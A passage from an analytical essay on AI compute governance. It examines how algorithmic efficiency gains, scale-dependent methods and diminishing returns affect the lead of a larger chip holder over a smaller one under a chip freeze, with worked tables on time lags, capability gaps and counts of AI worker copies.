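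These ratios depend on measuring compute in units of the old algorithm. In the new algorithm's units, the ratio is still exactly 10, because the smaller holder would need ten times its compute to train the same model as its rival. The figure of 108 mostly reflects how badly Kaplan's rule works in very large runs, and nobody would now use that rule to train them.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger models, with no new inventions between one and the next. All use a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

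Comparing the two holders' losses directly avoids having to choose a unit. On the fitted curves, a tenfold lead in compute left the larger holder 14 per cent closer to the floor when both used LSTMs and 19 per cent closer when both used Transformers, so its proportional lead grew. The absolute difference in loss is wider with Transformers between runs of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP (0.54 against 0.48), but narrower between runs of 10²² and 10²³ (0.15 against 0.19), because both Transformers are by then much nearer the floor. Nobody knows how a given difference in loss affects what models can do, so we can't tell from the steeper curve alone whether the larger holder's practical advantage grew.

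### How far the experiments can be trusted

The fitted curves come from very small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The estimated total gain also differs between and within versions of the paper. The first version put it at more than 20,000-fold at about 10²³ FLOP, while the latest gives 6,930 in its abstract, about twice the 3,360 in its main text. The total would range from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, even with the curves held to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress across that range.

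The LSTM may also be a weak baseline, because engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute. Some of the Transformer's advantage may therefore have come from the extra engineering work put into it. The comparison still holds for the LSTMs that people actually used, but this weakens the case that scale dependence is a property of the architecture.

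Other designs do show gains that grow with scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the best method enlarges a model during training instead of starting each size from scratch. Its multiplier was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and rose with compute. The effect may be larger for mixtures of experts. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, the 88 per cent figure is too low.

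### Gains that shrink

Some improvements instead help small runs most. The clearest evidence concerns data filtering, which discards low-quality web pages before training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a sample of 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The strictest version kept about 2 per cent of the text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters, often passing over the same text many times.

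The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any filtered version. Large models learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random, perhaps because the shuffled text still shows which words occur together. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found a similar pattern in models that match images to text, where keeping only the best tenth or fifth of the data worked best in short training runs but lost its value in long ones.

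In the formula, a shrinking gain is a negative s, which narrows the ratio. Under a freeze, though, this may matter little in practice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a standard filtered version once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. A freeze at today's sizes, around 10²⁶ FLOP, would keep both holders far below that threshold, where filtering is still the better choice.

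Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, are a more mixed case. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten of them after tuning each one carefully. The best newer optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW in models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute increases 144-fold between those two sizes, which gives an s of about −0.05 and would turn a ratio of 10 into 9. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) also found that the advantage of Muon, one of the newer optimisers, shrinks as models grow. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified Muon kept a speed-up of 20 to 30 per cent at 1.2 billion parameters, and its lead grew with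 the length of training. The advantage may have shrunk in the earlier results partly because nobody had yet adapted the methods to larger models.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) asks what progress would remain if compute were frozen. It sorts algorithms into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and tests five of them on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together produced a 3.5-fold gain on the smaller model. The two compute-dependent changes were forms of attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate words to one another, that need less computation. They made the smaller model worse and left the larger one roughly level with the baseline. The paper concludes that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it.

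The conclusion is reasonable, but two model sizes are too few to establish which changes depend on compute. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, so on this evidence they also depend on scale and help smaller models more. The result for sparse attention, one of the compute-dependent changes, is also odd. Its multiplier was slightly below 1 on the larger model, even though its final loss was lower than the baseline's, which by the paper's definition should give a multiplier of at least 1.

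Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may be the largest omission. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment, combined public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. These were also small runs, and the article suggests that data quality matters less for large models because they have spare capacity. Better recipes may therefore have favoured the holder of more chips while better data favoured the holder of fewer, but no experiment near the frontier has compared the two effects.

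### Do the gains compound?

The tables for a frozen stock assume that each year's gains multiply those of the year before, but Gundlach and colleagues found that individual gains do not simply multiply. When they reverted four components of the modern Transformer one at a time, the separate gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in the old one.

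*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found that data and recipes together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. The experiment's scores on a set of simple tests seem at first to disagree, because data and recipes contributed to them almost independently, and adding the two effects explained 88 per cent of the variation.

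An efficiency gain may also disappear as models change. A data filter that helps this year's model may do nothing for one trained with far more compute, and multiplying the filter's old gain into the total would then overstate progress at the frontier. The largest known gains have lasted, however. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and the Chinchilla correction yields a larger gain now than when DeepMind found it.

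Ho and colleagues fitted their threefold rate to the performance of whole models, so it doesn't depend on multiplying the gains from separate discoveries. That such gains don't multiply is therefore a stronger reason to distrust forecasts that add up expected inventions than to distrust the historical rate. Scale dependence is the more serious problem for the tables, because if part of the threefold rate came from running the same few algorithms on ever larger budgets, that part would disappear when the budgets stopped growing.

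### How long a cap on run size would hold

Forethought quantified this using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With training runs growing as they did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, or growing 1.9-fold a year, well below threefold.

Forethought infers that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold longer than a threefold yearly rate implies, and that this weakens the case for also restricting research on algorithms. If a capability today needs a hundred times more compute than the cap allows, developers would reach it under the cap in 4.2 years with threefold yearly efficiency gains, or 7.2 years with 1.9-fold gains. At a compute ratio of 10 to 1, the same slowdown would lengthen the time lag from 2.1 years to 3.6.

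Even 1.9-fold may be too fast, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one event, the arrival of the Transformer. But there are also reasons to think it is too slow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs were growing. Under a lasting cap, they would look for ways to make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Forethought adds that past progress at small scales may be a poor guide to how many improvements remain to be found at current scales. And Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

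The experiments and the 13-month figure also leave out the later stages of training. Forethought thinks the biggest recent advance was probably reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models. It expects the gain from this method to grow with scale, since a model that almost never solves a problem gives the method little to reinforce. But it admits the evidence is only suggestive, and no one has measured how the gain varies with compute.

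If the gains from new algorithms do grow with scale, the choice between capping run size and freezing chip stocks affects the ratio between the two holders as well as the pace of progress. Under a cap that both holders have enough chips to reach, their largest runs are the same size and get the same multiplier from each new algorithm. A freeze on chip stocks lets the larger holder keep training bigger models than its rival, so it would gain more from each algorithm whose benefit grows with scale.

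## Two models of whether the smaller holder catches up

How much the larger holder's lead matters depends on what the extra compute lets it do. Two papers model how capabilities spread as AI gets cheaper to train. One concludes that the largest investors can stay ahead while everyone improves, while the other concludes that cheap models will eventually perform almost as well as expensive ones. Both assume that better algorithms help everyone. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how performance improves with compute.

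### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money a developer spends on training. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(investment))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, for large investors as well as small ones.

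The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor is far beyond X and may already have a second, more dangerous capability that the others lack.

For simplicity, the example assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions would roughly hold under a freeze on chips, but the freeze would also stop the gains from cheaper hardware. The smaller holder would still benefit from the access effect, but only as fast as algorithms improved.

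The paper's curves are conceptual, so the model shows the order in which developers reach a capability but not how far apart they are. Pilz and colleagues also describe a case in which the lead shrinks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra investment since then has brought almost no improvement. When performance has a ceiling, the leader slows down as it nears that ceiling and the others catch up.

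### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that something similar will happen to language models in general. They belong to the MIT group that later compared LSTMs with Transformers. Their model uses a scaling law for loss, L:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective training compute, 1.7 is the floor, and the rest is the reducible loss.

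Two developers start with $1,000 each. The first spends the same amount every year, while the second multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold a year for both, so effective compute grows about 4-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. The ratio of their effective compute grows without limit, but the difference in their loss eventually shrinks toward zero because both approach the minimum possible loss.

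With these growth rates, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. If loss falls more slowly with compute, as an older scaling law predicted, the difference peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that stopping investment growth after five years in the model hardly changed the difference.

Under a freeze the ratio stays constant, so the smaller holder does better than in the MIT model and the gap in loss falls from the first day. Suppose reducible loss is proportional to E^(−0.15), where E is effective compute, and the compute ratio is 10. If the larger holder's reducible loss is 1.00, the smaller one's is 10^0.15, or 1.41. Each tripling of efficiency cuts both losses by 15 per cent. After five triplings, the larger holder's loss is 0.44 and the smaller one's is 0.62. The absolute gap in effective compute has grown 243-fold, but the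 gap in loss has fallen from 0.41 to 0.18.

The smaller holder's reducible loss is still 1.41 times its rival's, so the ratio stays constant even here. The absolute gap also narrows more slowly if the exponent is smaller. It would fall only from 0.24 to 0.14 with the exponent of 0.093 that the MIT group later measured for small Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues convert differences in loss into the amount of text an ideal observer would have to read to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. That amount, in tokens, is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. Under their scaling law, models trained with 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP differ in loss by 0.043, so the observer would need about 60 tokens. After efficiency triples five times, the observer would need about 145.

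Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to run, the best scores had moved close to the best scores overall by 2025. Among models with similar numbers of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. The price comparison is less relevant to a rival under a freeze, because a cheap model may be good only because its developer first trained an expensive one.

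### From compute to capability

Two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in usefulness, partly because small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task of many steps, and the chance of a mistake at each step is proportional to reducible loss. If the larger holder's model errs on 1 per cent of steps, the smaller holder's errs on 1.41 per cent. The table shows both models through five triplings of efficiency. It also includes a capability score that rises with the logarithm of compute, using the average slope from Ho and colleagues' capability scale and setting the smaller holder's initial score to zero.

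| Measure | Larger, year 0 | Smaller, year 0 | Gap | Larger, year 5 | Smaller, year 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2,430 | 243 | 2,187 |
| Reducible loss | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Success on a 100-step task | 37% | 24% | 12 points | 64% | 54% | 11 points |
| Capability score | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Steps in a task it completes half the time | 69 | 49 | 20 | 158 | 112 | 46 |

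The gap in loss shrinks quickly, and the gap in success on the 100-step task shrinks slowly. The gap in capability score stays constant, while the gap in the length of task each model can complete more than doubles. The physical chips are the same in every row.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap on it shrinks to zero even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's, and "mighty" if some gap remains. Every measure with a maximum is meek. For example, a benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so both developers end up near the top. Measures without a maximum are meek only if they grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

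That boundary assumes a growing compute ratio. With the ratio fixed at R, the gap on a measure P is

P(R × E) − P(E)

If P is the logarithm of E, the gap is ln R at every date. If P grows steadily but more slowly than the logarithm, the gap shrinks to zero, and if P grows faster, the gap widens. A freeze therefore makes the most difference on a logarithmic measure of capability, where the gap would otherwise keep growing. With America's 7-to-1 lead, the gap would stay at 0.33 points on Ho and colleagues' scale throughout the freeze. Without a freeze, the growth rates assumed earlier would raise the ratio to 18 to 1 in three years and the gap to 0.48 points.

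A lot depends, then, on how well the evidence supports the logarithmic form. Ho and colleagues could fit it to only twelve Llama models. They distrusted the slope for the newest generation, which was 0.12 compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the older two, but found no good reason to exclude it. When they also allowed models trained by distillation, they could add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had a slope of 0.15.

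Some of the result also depends on the scale's assumption that a model's score on any benchmark follows a particular S-shaped curve as capability rises. A different curve would stretch parts of the scale. But the scale does predict a model's time horizon, a measure from outside the benchmarks defined as how long people need for the tasks the model completes half the time. On models that METR, a research organisation, had tested separately, capability scores explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

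Fogelson and colleagues cite two other studies that link benchmark results to the logarithm of compute, and offer an explanation. If an answer needs T correct tokens, the chance of an error is roughly T times the reducible loss, as long as both are small. Reducible loss falls as a power of compute, so the logarithm of the error rate falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, and each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute, or four years of threefold annual efficiency gains.

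The logarithmic form is therefore a reasonable working assumption over the range developers have explored. Nobody has shown that it holds for another 243-fold increase, or that new algorithms leave the slope unchanged. At a ratio of 10, an algorithm that raised the slope from 0.12 to 0.20 would widen the gap from 0.28 to 0.46 points without any change in chips.

A constant gap on this scale is large in practice. Ho and colleagues' average slope and their formula for time horizons together imply that ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 4.2 times as long. If the smaller holder's best model could do tasks that take a person a day, the larger holder's could do tasks that take most of a working week. Several years later, the two models might be able to do tasks that take a month and four months. Which measure matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks the work every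 hour mostly cares about success on one-hour tasks, where the two models become hard to tell apart, but one who wants to hand over an entire project would notice the difference for much longer.

### Reaching a threshold first

A holder may also care more about whether its model can do one particular thing, such as exploit a software vulnerability or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory protocol, than about how good the model is overall. Average loss is a poor guide to such skills because it is averaged over all the text that a model predicts. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 10 to 90 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0022. The loss difference of 0.043 between the runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP could account for about twenty such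 skills. Five years later, the much smaller difference could still account for eight.

Some skills appear over a fairly narrow range of compute. Pilz and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example, though they note that most such jumps are fast but continuous improvements. If the larger holder has 10 times as much compute as the smaller one, it can easily be past that range while the smaller one is still below it.

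The time lag then gives the larger holder a temporary monopoly, which Heim and Pilz call the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. A developer can use this period to study the new capability, warn governments and prepare defences. For instance, a developer whose model is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw can help owners repair their systems before anyone else's model can attack them.

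Defenders cannot always use the time. Even with an excellent model of proteins, they may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with the help of a weaker model. Some dangerous models may also need so little compute that nobody would have a monopoly on them to begin with. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took and a millionth of what today's largest runs take.

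The larger holder can also use the critical period to entrench itself. A company may win customers who find it costly to switch, and a state may gain a military or economic position that its rival cannot undo. Gundlach and colleagues describe the period as a chance both for trusted organisations to develop safety procedures and for small groups to accumulate power.

Once both holders have passed the threshold, a larger compute gap adds little to that capability. In chess, for example, beating the world champion took a specialised IBM supercomputer in 1997, but any cheap smartphone can do it now. A much larger computer still plays better chess than the phone, but both can beat the best human players.

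The compute ratio does matter if the two computers play each other. In several board games, researchers have found that Elo ratings, which are used to predict who will win, rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a fixed compute ratio gives a constant rating difference. If ten times the compute gives the larger holder three-to-one odds of winning today, it will still have those odds after efficiency has tripled five times. The advantage fades only if both get close to perfect play. Pilz and colleagues expect financial trading and lawsuits to work similarly, since a model's value there depends on beating somebody else's.

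Cyber operations have elements of both models. Two holders that can each break into a given system have passed the same threshold, but the one with more compute may attack more targets or adapt faster to the other's defences.

### When the smaller holder never arrives

The smaller holder reaches every threshold only if algorithms keep improving for long enough. Suppose the efficiency multiplier A has a maximum, A_max, because researchers run out of improvements or because training physically requires some minimum amount of compute. Effective compute is then limited to A_max × C₁ for the larger holder and A_max × C₂ for the smaller, so the smaller holder can never reach a threshold between those limits.

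With stocks of 10 and 1 and a maximum multiplier of 100, only the larger holder can ever reach capabilities that need between 100 and 1,000 units. A higher maximum would raise both ends of this range, but the top would still be 10 times the bottom, because that is the ratio of the two stocks. Suppose a negotiator thinks that a decisive capability needs somewhere between one and 100,000 units, with every tenfold step equally likely. The chance that only the larger holder can reach it is then one in five, or 17 per cent if the compute ratio is 7.

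The lag would grow well before progress stopped. If A initially grows at a rate of tripling per year, but that rate falls smoothly so that A approaches 100 without reaching it, the lag is 2.9 years for a threshold of 10 units and 6.1 years for a threshold of 50. The larger holder reaches 100 units after 2.9 years, and the smaller one never does.

Secrecy can have a similar effect even where there is no technical limit. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. If the larger holder's efficiency triples every year while the smaller holder's doubles, the lag rises from 2.1 years to 4.5 years for a threshold of 90 units and to 5.7 years for 900 units. The gap in reducible loss shrinks only from 0.41 to 0.40 in five years.

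Fogelson and colleagues point out that the two parties still converge on meek measures in the long run if some progress is shared. They infer that export controls on chips only delay a rival's access to such capabilities. This holds in their model, where progress never ends. If progress has a ceiling, a freeze that fixes the ratio could turn the delay into permanent exclusion. The smaller party would then have good reason to fear a freeze, even if it expected to match its rival on most benchmarks.

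### How far behind followers are now

For comparison with real models, the lag formula predicts that a holder with a tenth of the compute will trail by 25 months if efficiency triples each year, 10 months if it grows 16-fold, and 7 months if it grows 60-fold.

Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison also roughly measures how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of four months since January, and by an average of 8 points on its Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months and 7 points.

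*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed models with similar skills in hacking and cyber defence. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

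These lags are much closer to the 7 to 10 months of the faster catch-up rates than to 25 months. Some may be too short, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. But some of the difference between public and private results could arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

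A lag in months can also make the follower seem closer than it is on a given day. On a personal web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But by the time GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model scored 60. Similarly, the 8 points in Epoch AI's comparison roughly equal the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

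A fairer test of the formula uses the compute of individual models. Epoch AI estimates training compute for some of the models on its list, so we can pair American and Chinese models with similar scores and see how much later the Chinese one appeared.

| American model | Chinese model | Compute ratio | Predicted lag at 3x a year | Predicted lag at 16x to 60x | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
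| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8 | 23 months | 6 to 9 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 11 | 27 months | 7 to 11 months | 6 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 86 | 49 months | 13 to 19 months | 7 months |

In every pair, the Chinese model arrived sooner than expected even at the 60-fold rate. But the pairs favour the follower, because they were chosen for similar scores and the Chinese models in them are among the most efficient. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly below GPT-5, at 148.2 against 150.0. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, passed GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the Grok pair probably reflects how much compute xAI used more than how fast algorithms improved.

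Growing compute could also explain short lags, since neither side's compute was frozen. If a follower's training compute grew fivefold a year, in line with the frontier trend, and its algorithms improved threefold, its effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. It would then make up a tenfold shortfall in about ten months, without unusually fast algorithmic progress.

This does not seem to be what happened in China in 2025. Training took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1's May version and about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, eight months later. The score rose by 6 points, from 142.2 to 148.2, while training compute rose by less than half. The best closed models on Epoch AI's list were about 5 points ahead at the start of that period and 6 points ahead at the end. Chinese developers roughly kept pace with the frontier for a short time while their training runs stayed almost the same size.

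Some of their improvement came from their own research and some from methods that others had published. Some may also have come from distilling American models, whose compute is not included in the training figures. If the larger holder restricted access to its models and published less during a freeze, the smaller one would depend more on its own discoveries, and the lag could grow from several months towards the two years that threefold progress implies.

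The division of compute among firms also affects the lag between two models, which depends on the size of their training runs and not on national totals. OpenAI used about an eighth of the American stock at the end of 2025. If the United States pooled the whole stock in one project, its largest training run could be eight times as big. With no change on the Chinese side, that would add nine months to the lag at 16-fold yearly gains and almost two years at threefold gains.

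## AI workers and the research they do on frozen chips

Once a model is trained, its developer can run as many copies at once as its chips allow, and each copy can work on something different. The number of copies is proportional to the compute used for inference and to how efficiently the model runs. If the larger chip holder can run 10,000 copies and the smaller one 1,000, tripling efficiency raises those numbers to 30,000 and 3,000. The larger holder's lead grows from 9,000 copies to 27,000, and each additional copy can do as much work as the earlier ones. This is the strongest argument for measuring the gap in absolute terms.

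In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run. It put OpenAI's inference hardware at about 480,000 H100-equivalents and GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, then converted that output into a number of human workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure its output would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate, which covers only tasks that AI could already do, was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. A year later, Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

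Seven million workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 per chip. OpenAI used roughly 44 per cent of its chips for inference. If America and China did the same with their 14 million and 2 million chips, they could run about 90 million and 13 million workers. If efficiency then tripled, the gap would grow from 77 million to 231 million. Epoch AI's interval is so wide that the initial gap could be anywhere from 4 million to 3 billion. America would still have 7 times as many workers as China, because a mistake about how many tokens a day's work takes changes both counts by the same factor.

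Such counts are comparable only if the copies are equally good. Tadepalli argues it is implausible that any number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A holder with many copies of a weaker model may likewise be unable to do better research than a holder with fewer copies of a stronger one.

### Fixed tasks and contests

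The absolute number of copies matters most when the amount of work doesn't depend on AI. Suppose a country has 100,000 computer systems, and one copy takes a month to find the flaws in one system, whether to repair or exploit them. The table shows what share of the systems each holder could search in a month.

| Year | Larger holder's copies | Smaller holder's copies | Larger: share done | Smaller: share done | Gap |
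|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| 2 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 9% | 81 points |
| 3 | 270,000 | 27,000 | 100% | 27% | 73 points |
| 4 | 810,000 | 81,000 | 100% | 81% | 19 points |
| 5 | 2,430,000 | 243,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap in work done triples each year for two years, along with the gap in copies. Then the larger holder has no systems left to work on, and the smaller one catches up. The difference is most dangerous or most useful around years 2 and 3, when the larger holder could secure or disable almost everything within a month and its rival could not. The gap in waiting time shrinks from the start. At first, the larger holder would need 10 months to get through all the systems and the smaller one 100 months. By year 3, they would need 11 days and 3.7 months.

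This depends on the number of systems staying fixed. If AI-written software made that number triple every year as well, the larger holder could always cover 10 per cent of the systems in a month and the smaller one 1 per cent.

When copies work against one another, the ratio matters more. Suppose the larger holder has 10,000 copies searching a program for flaws to repair, while the smaller holder has 1,000 searching it for flaws to exploit. If all copies are equally good and search at random, the larger holder has a ten-in-eleven chance of finding any given flaw first. The odds are the same with 30,000 copies against 3,000. The smaller holder would still find about 100 out of 1,100 flaws first, and an attacker may need only one.

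### Too many copies on one problem

Copies that work on the same problem interfere with each other much more than copies that repair separate systems. Two research teams that find the same algorithm, for example, have achieved no more than one team would have. If useful output rises with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies produce 3.2 times as much as 1,000. Tripling both numbers leaves that ratio unchanged, while the absolute gap in output grows 1.7-fold instead of threefold.

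In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the limit may be stricter than this. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. In AI research, more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten a sequence of steps that each depend on the previous result. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

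At any moment, then, adding researchers beyond a certain number is useless, and this limit rises only as tools for dividing and combining their work improve. Suppose the limit is 5,000. The larger holder, with 10,000 copies, already has twice as many as it can use. The smaller one reaches 5,000 after a year and a half of threefold gains, and from then on the two do the same amount of research. But automated researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects them to raise the limit considerably. The larger holder may also develop better coordination methods first.

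### Unequal rates of progress

Most of the tables so far assume that both holders' algorithms improve at the same rate, but AI research could break that assumption. If more chips produce more discoveries, the larger holder's efficiency multiplier grows faster, even if each discovery would help either holder's training runs equally.

Suppose the rate of progress rises with compute to the power 0.3. Ten to the power 0.3 is about 2, so a holder with ten times the compute improves twice as fast, meaning that its efficiency multiplier doubles in half the time. If the larger holder improves threefold a year, the smaller one improves by the square root of 3, or 1.73-fold. The table compares this case with one where both improve at the same rate and one where the smaller holder improves fourfold a year. Gaps are in units of the smaller holder's initial compute.

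| Year | Both 3x: ratio | Gap | 3x against 1.73x: ratio | Gap | 3x against 4x: ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 27 | 17 | 28 | 7.5 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 81 | 30 | 87 | 5.6 | 74 |
| 3 | 10 | 243 | 52 | 265 | 4.2 | 206 |
| 7 | 10 | 19,683 | 463 | 21,823 | 1.3 | 5,486 |
| 8 | 10 | 59,049 | 802 | 65,528 | 1.0 | 74 |

When the smaller holder improves more slowly, the ratio rises more than fivefold in three years, while the absolute gap is only 9 per cent larger than with equal progress. The gap consists almost entirely of the larger holder's compute, so the smaller holder's progress barely affects it. Slower progress has a greater effect on the time lag. The smaller holder takes 4.2 years instead of 2.1 to reach its rival's starting level. It reaches 90 units six years after the larger holder, and the lag keeps growing for higher thresholds. With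 America's lead of 7 to 1, the same exponent would slow China's progress to 1.85-fold a year and raise the ratio to 30 in three years.

If a follower improves fourfold a year and the leader threefold, the follower needs ln 10 / ln (4/3), or about eight years, to overcome a tenfold lead. The absolute gap grows for the first seven years, to more than 5,000 units, and closes in the last ten months. An observer who watched only the absolute gap would think the follower was falling behind until shortly before it caught up. Copying could let a follower improve this much faster than the leader, but the advantage would fade as it ran out of things to copy.

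The exponent of 0.3 is only an assumption, but Tadepalli's model gives some idea of when it would be right. The model treats research as a range of tasks, all of which are necessary and some of which only people can do. With a human staff L, AI labour X (measured in human researchers) and a share α of tasks that AI can perform, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

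The parameter σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Suppose both holders employ the same number of people. The larger holder has AI labour equal to 100 times its human staff, and the smaller has 10 times. The table gives each holder's research output as a multiple of what its people would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Larger holder's advantage |
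|---|---|---|---|
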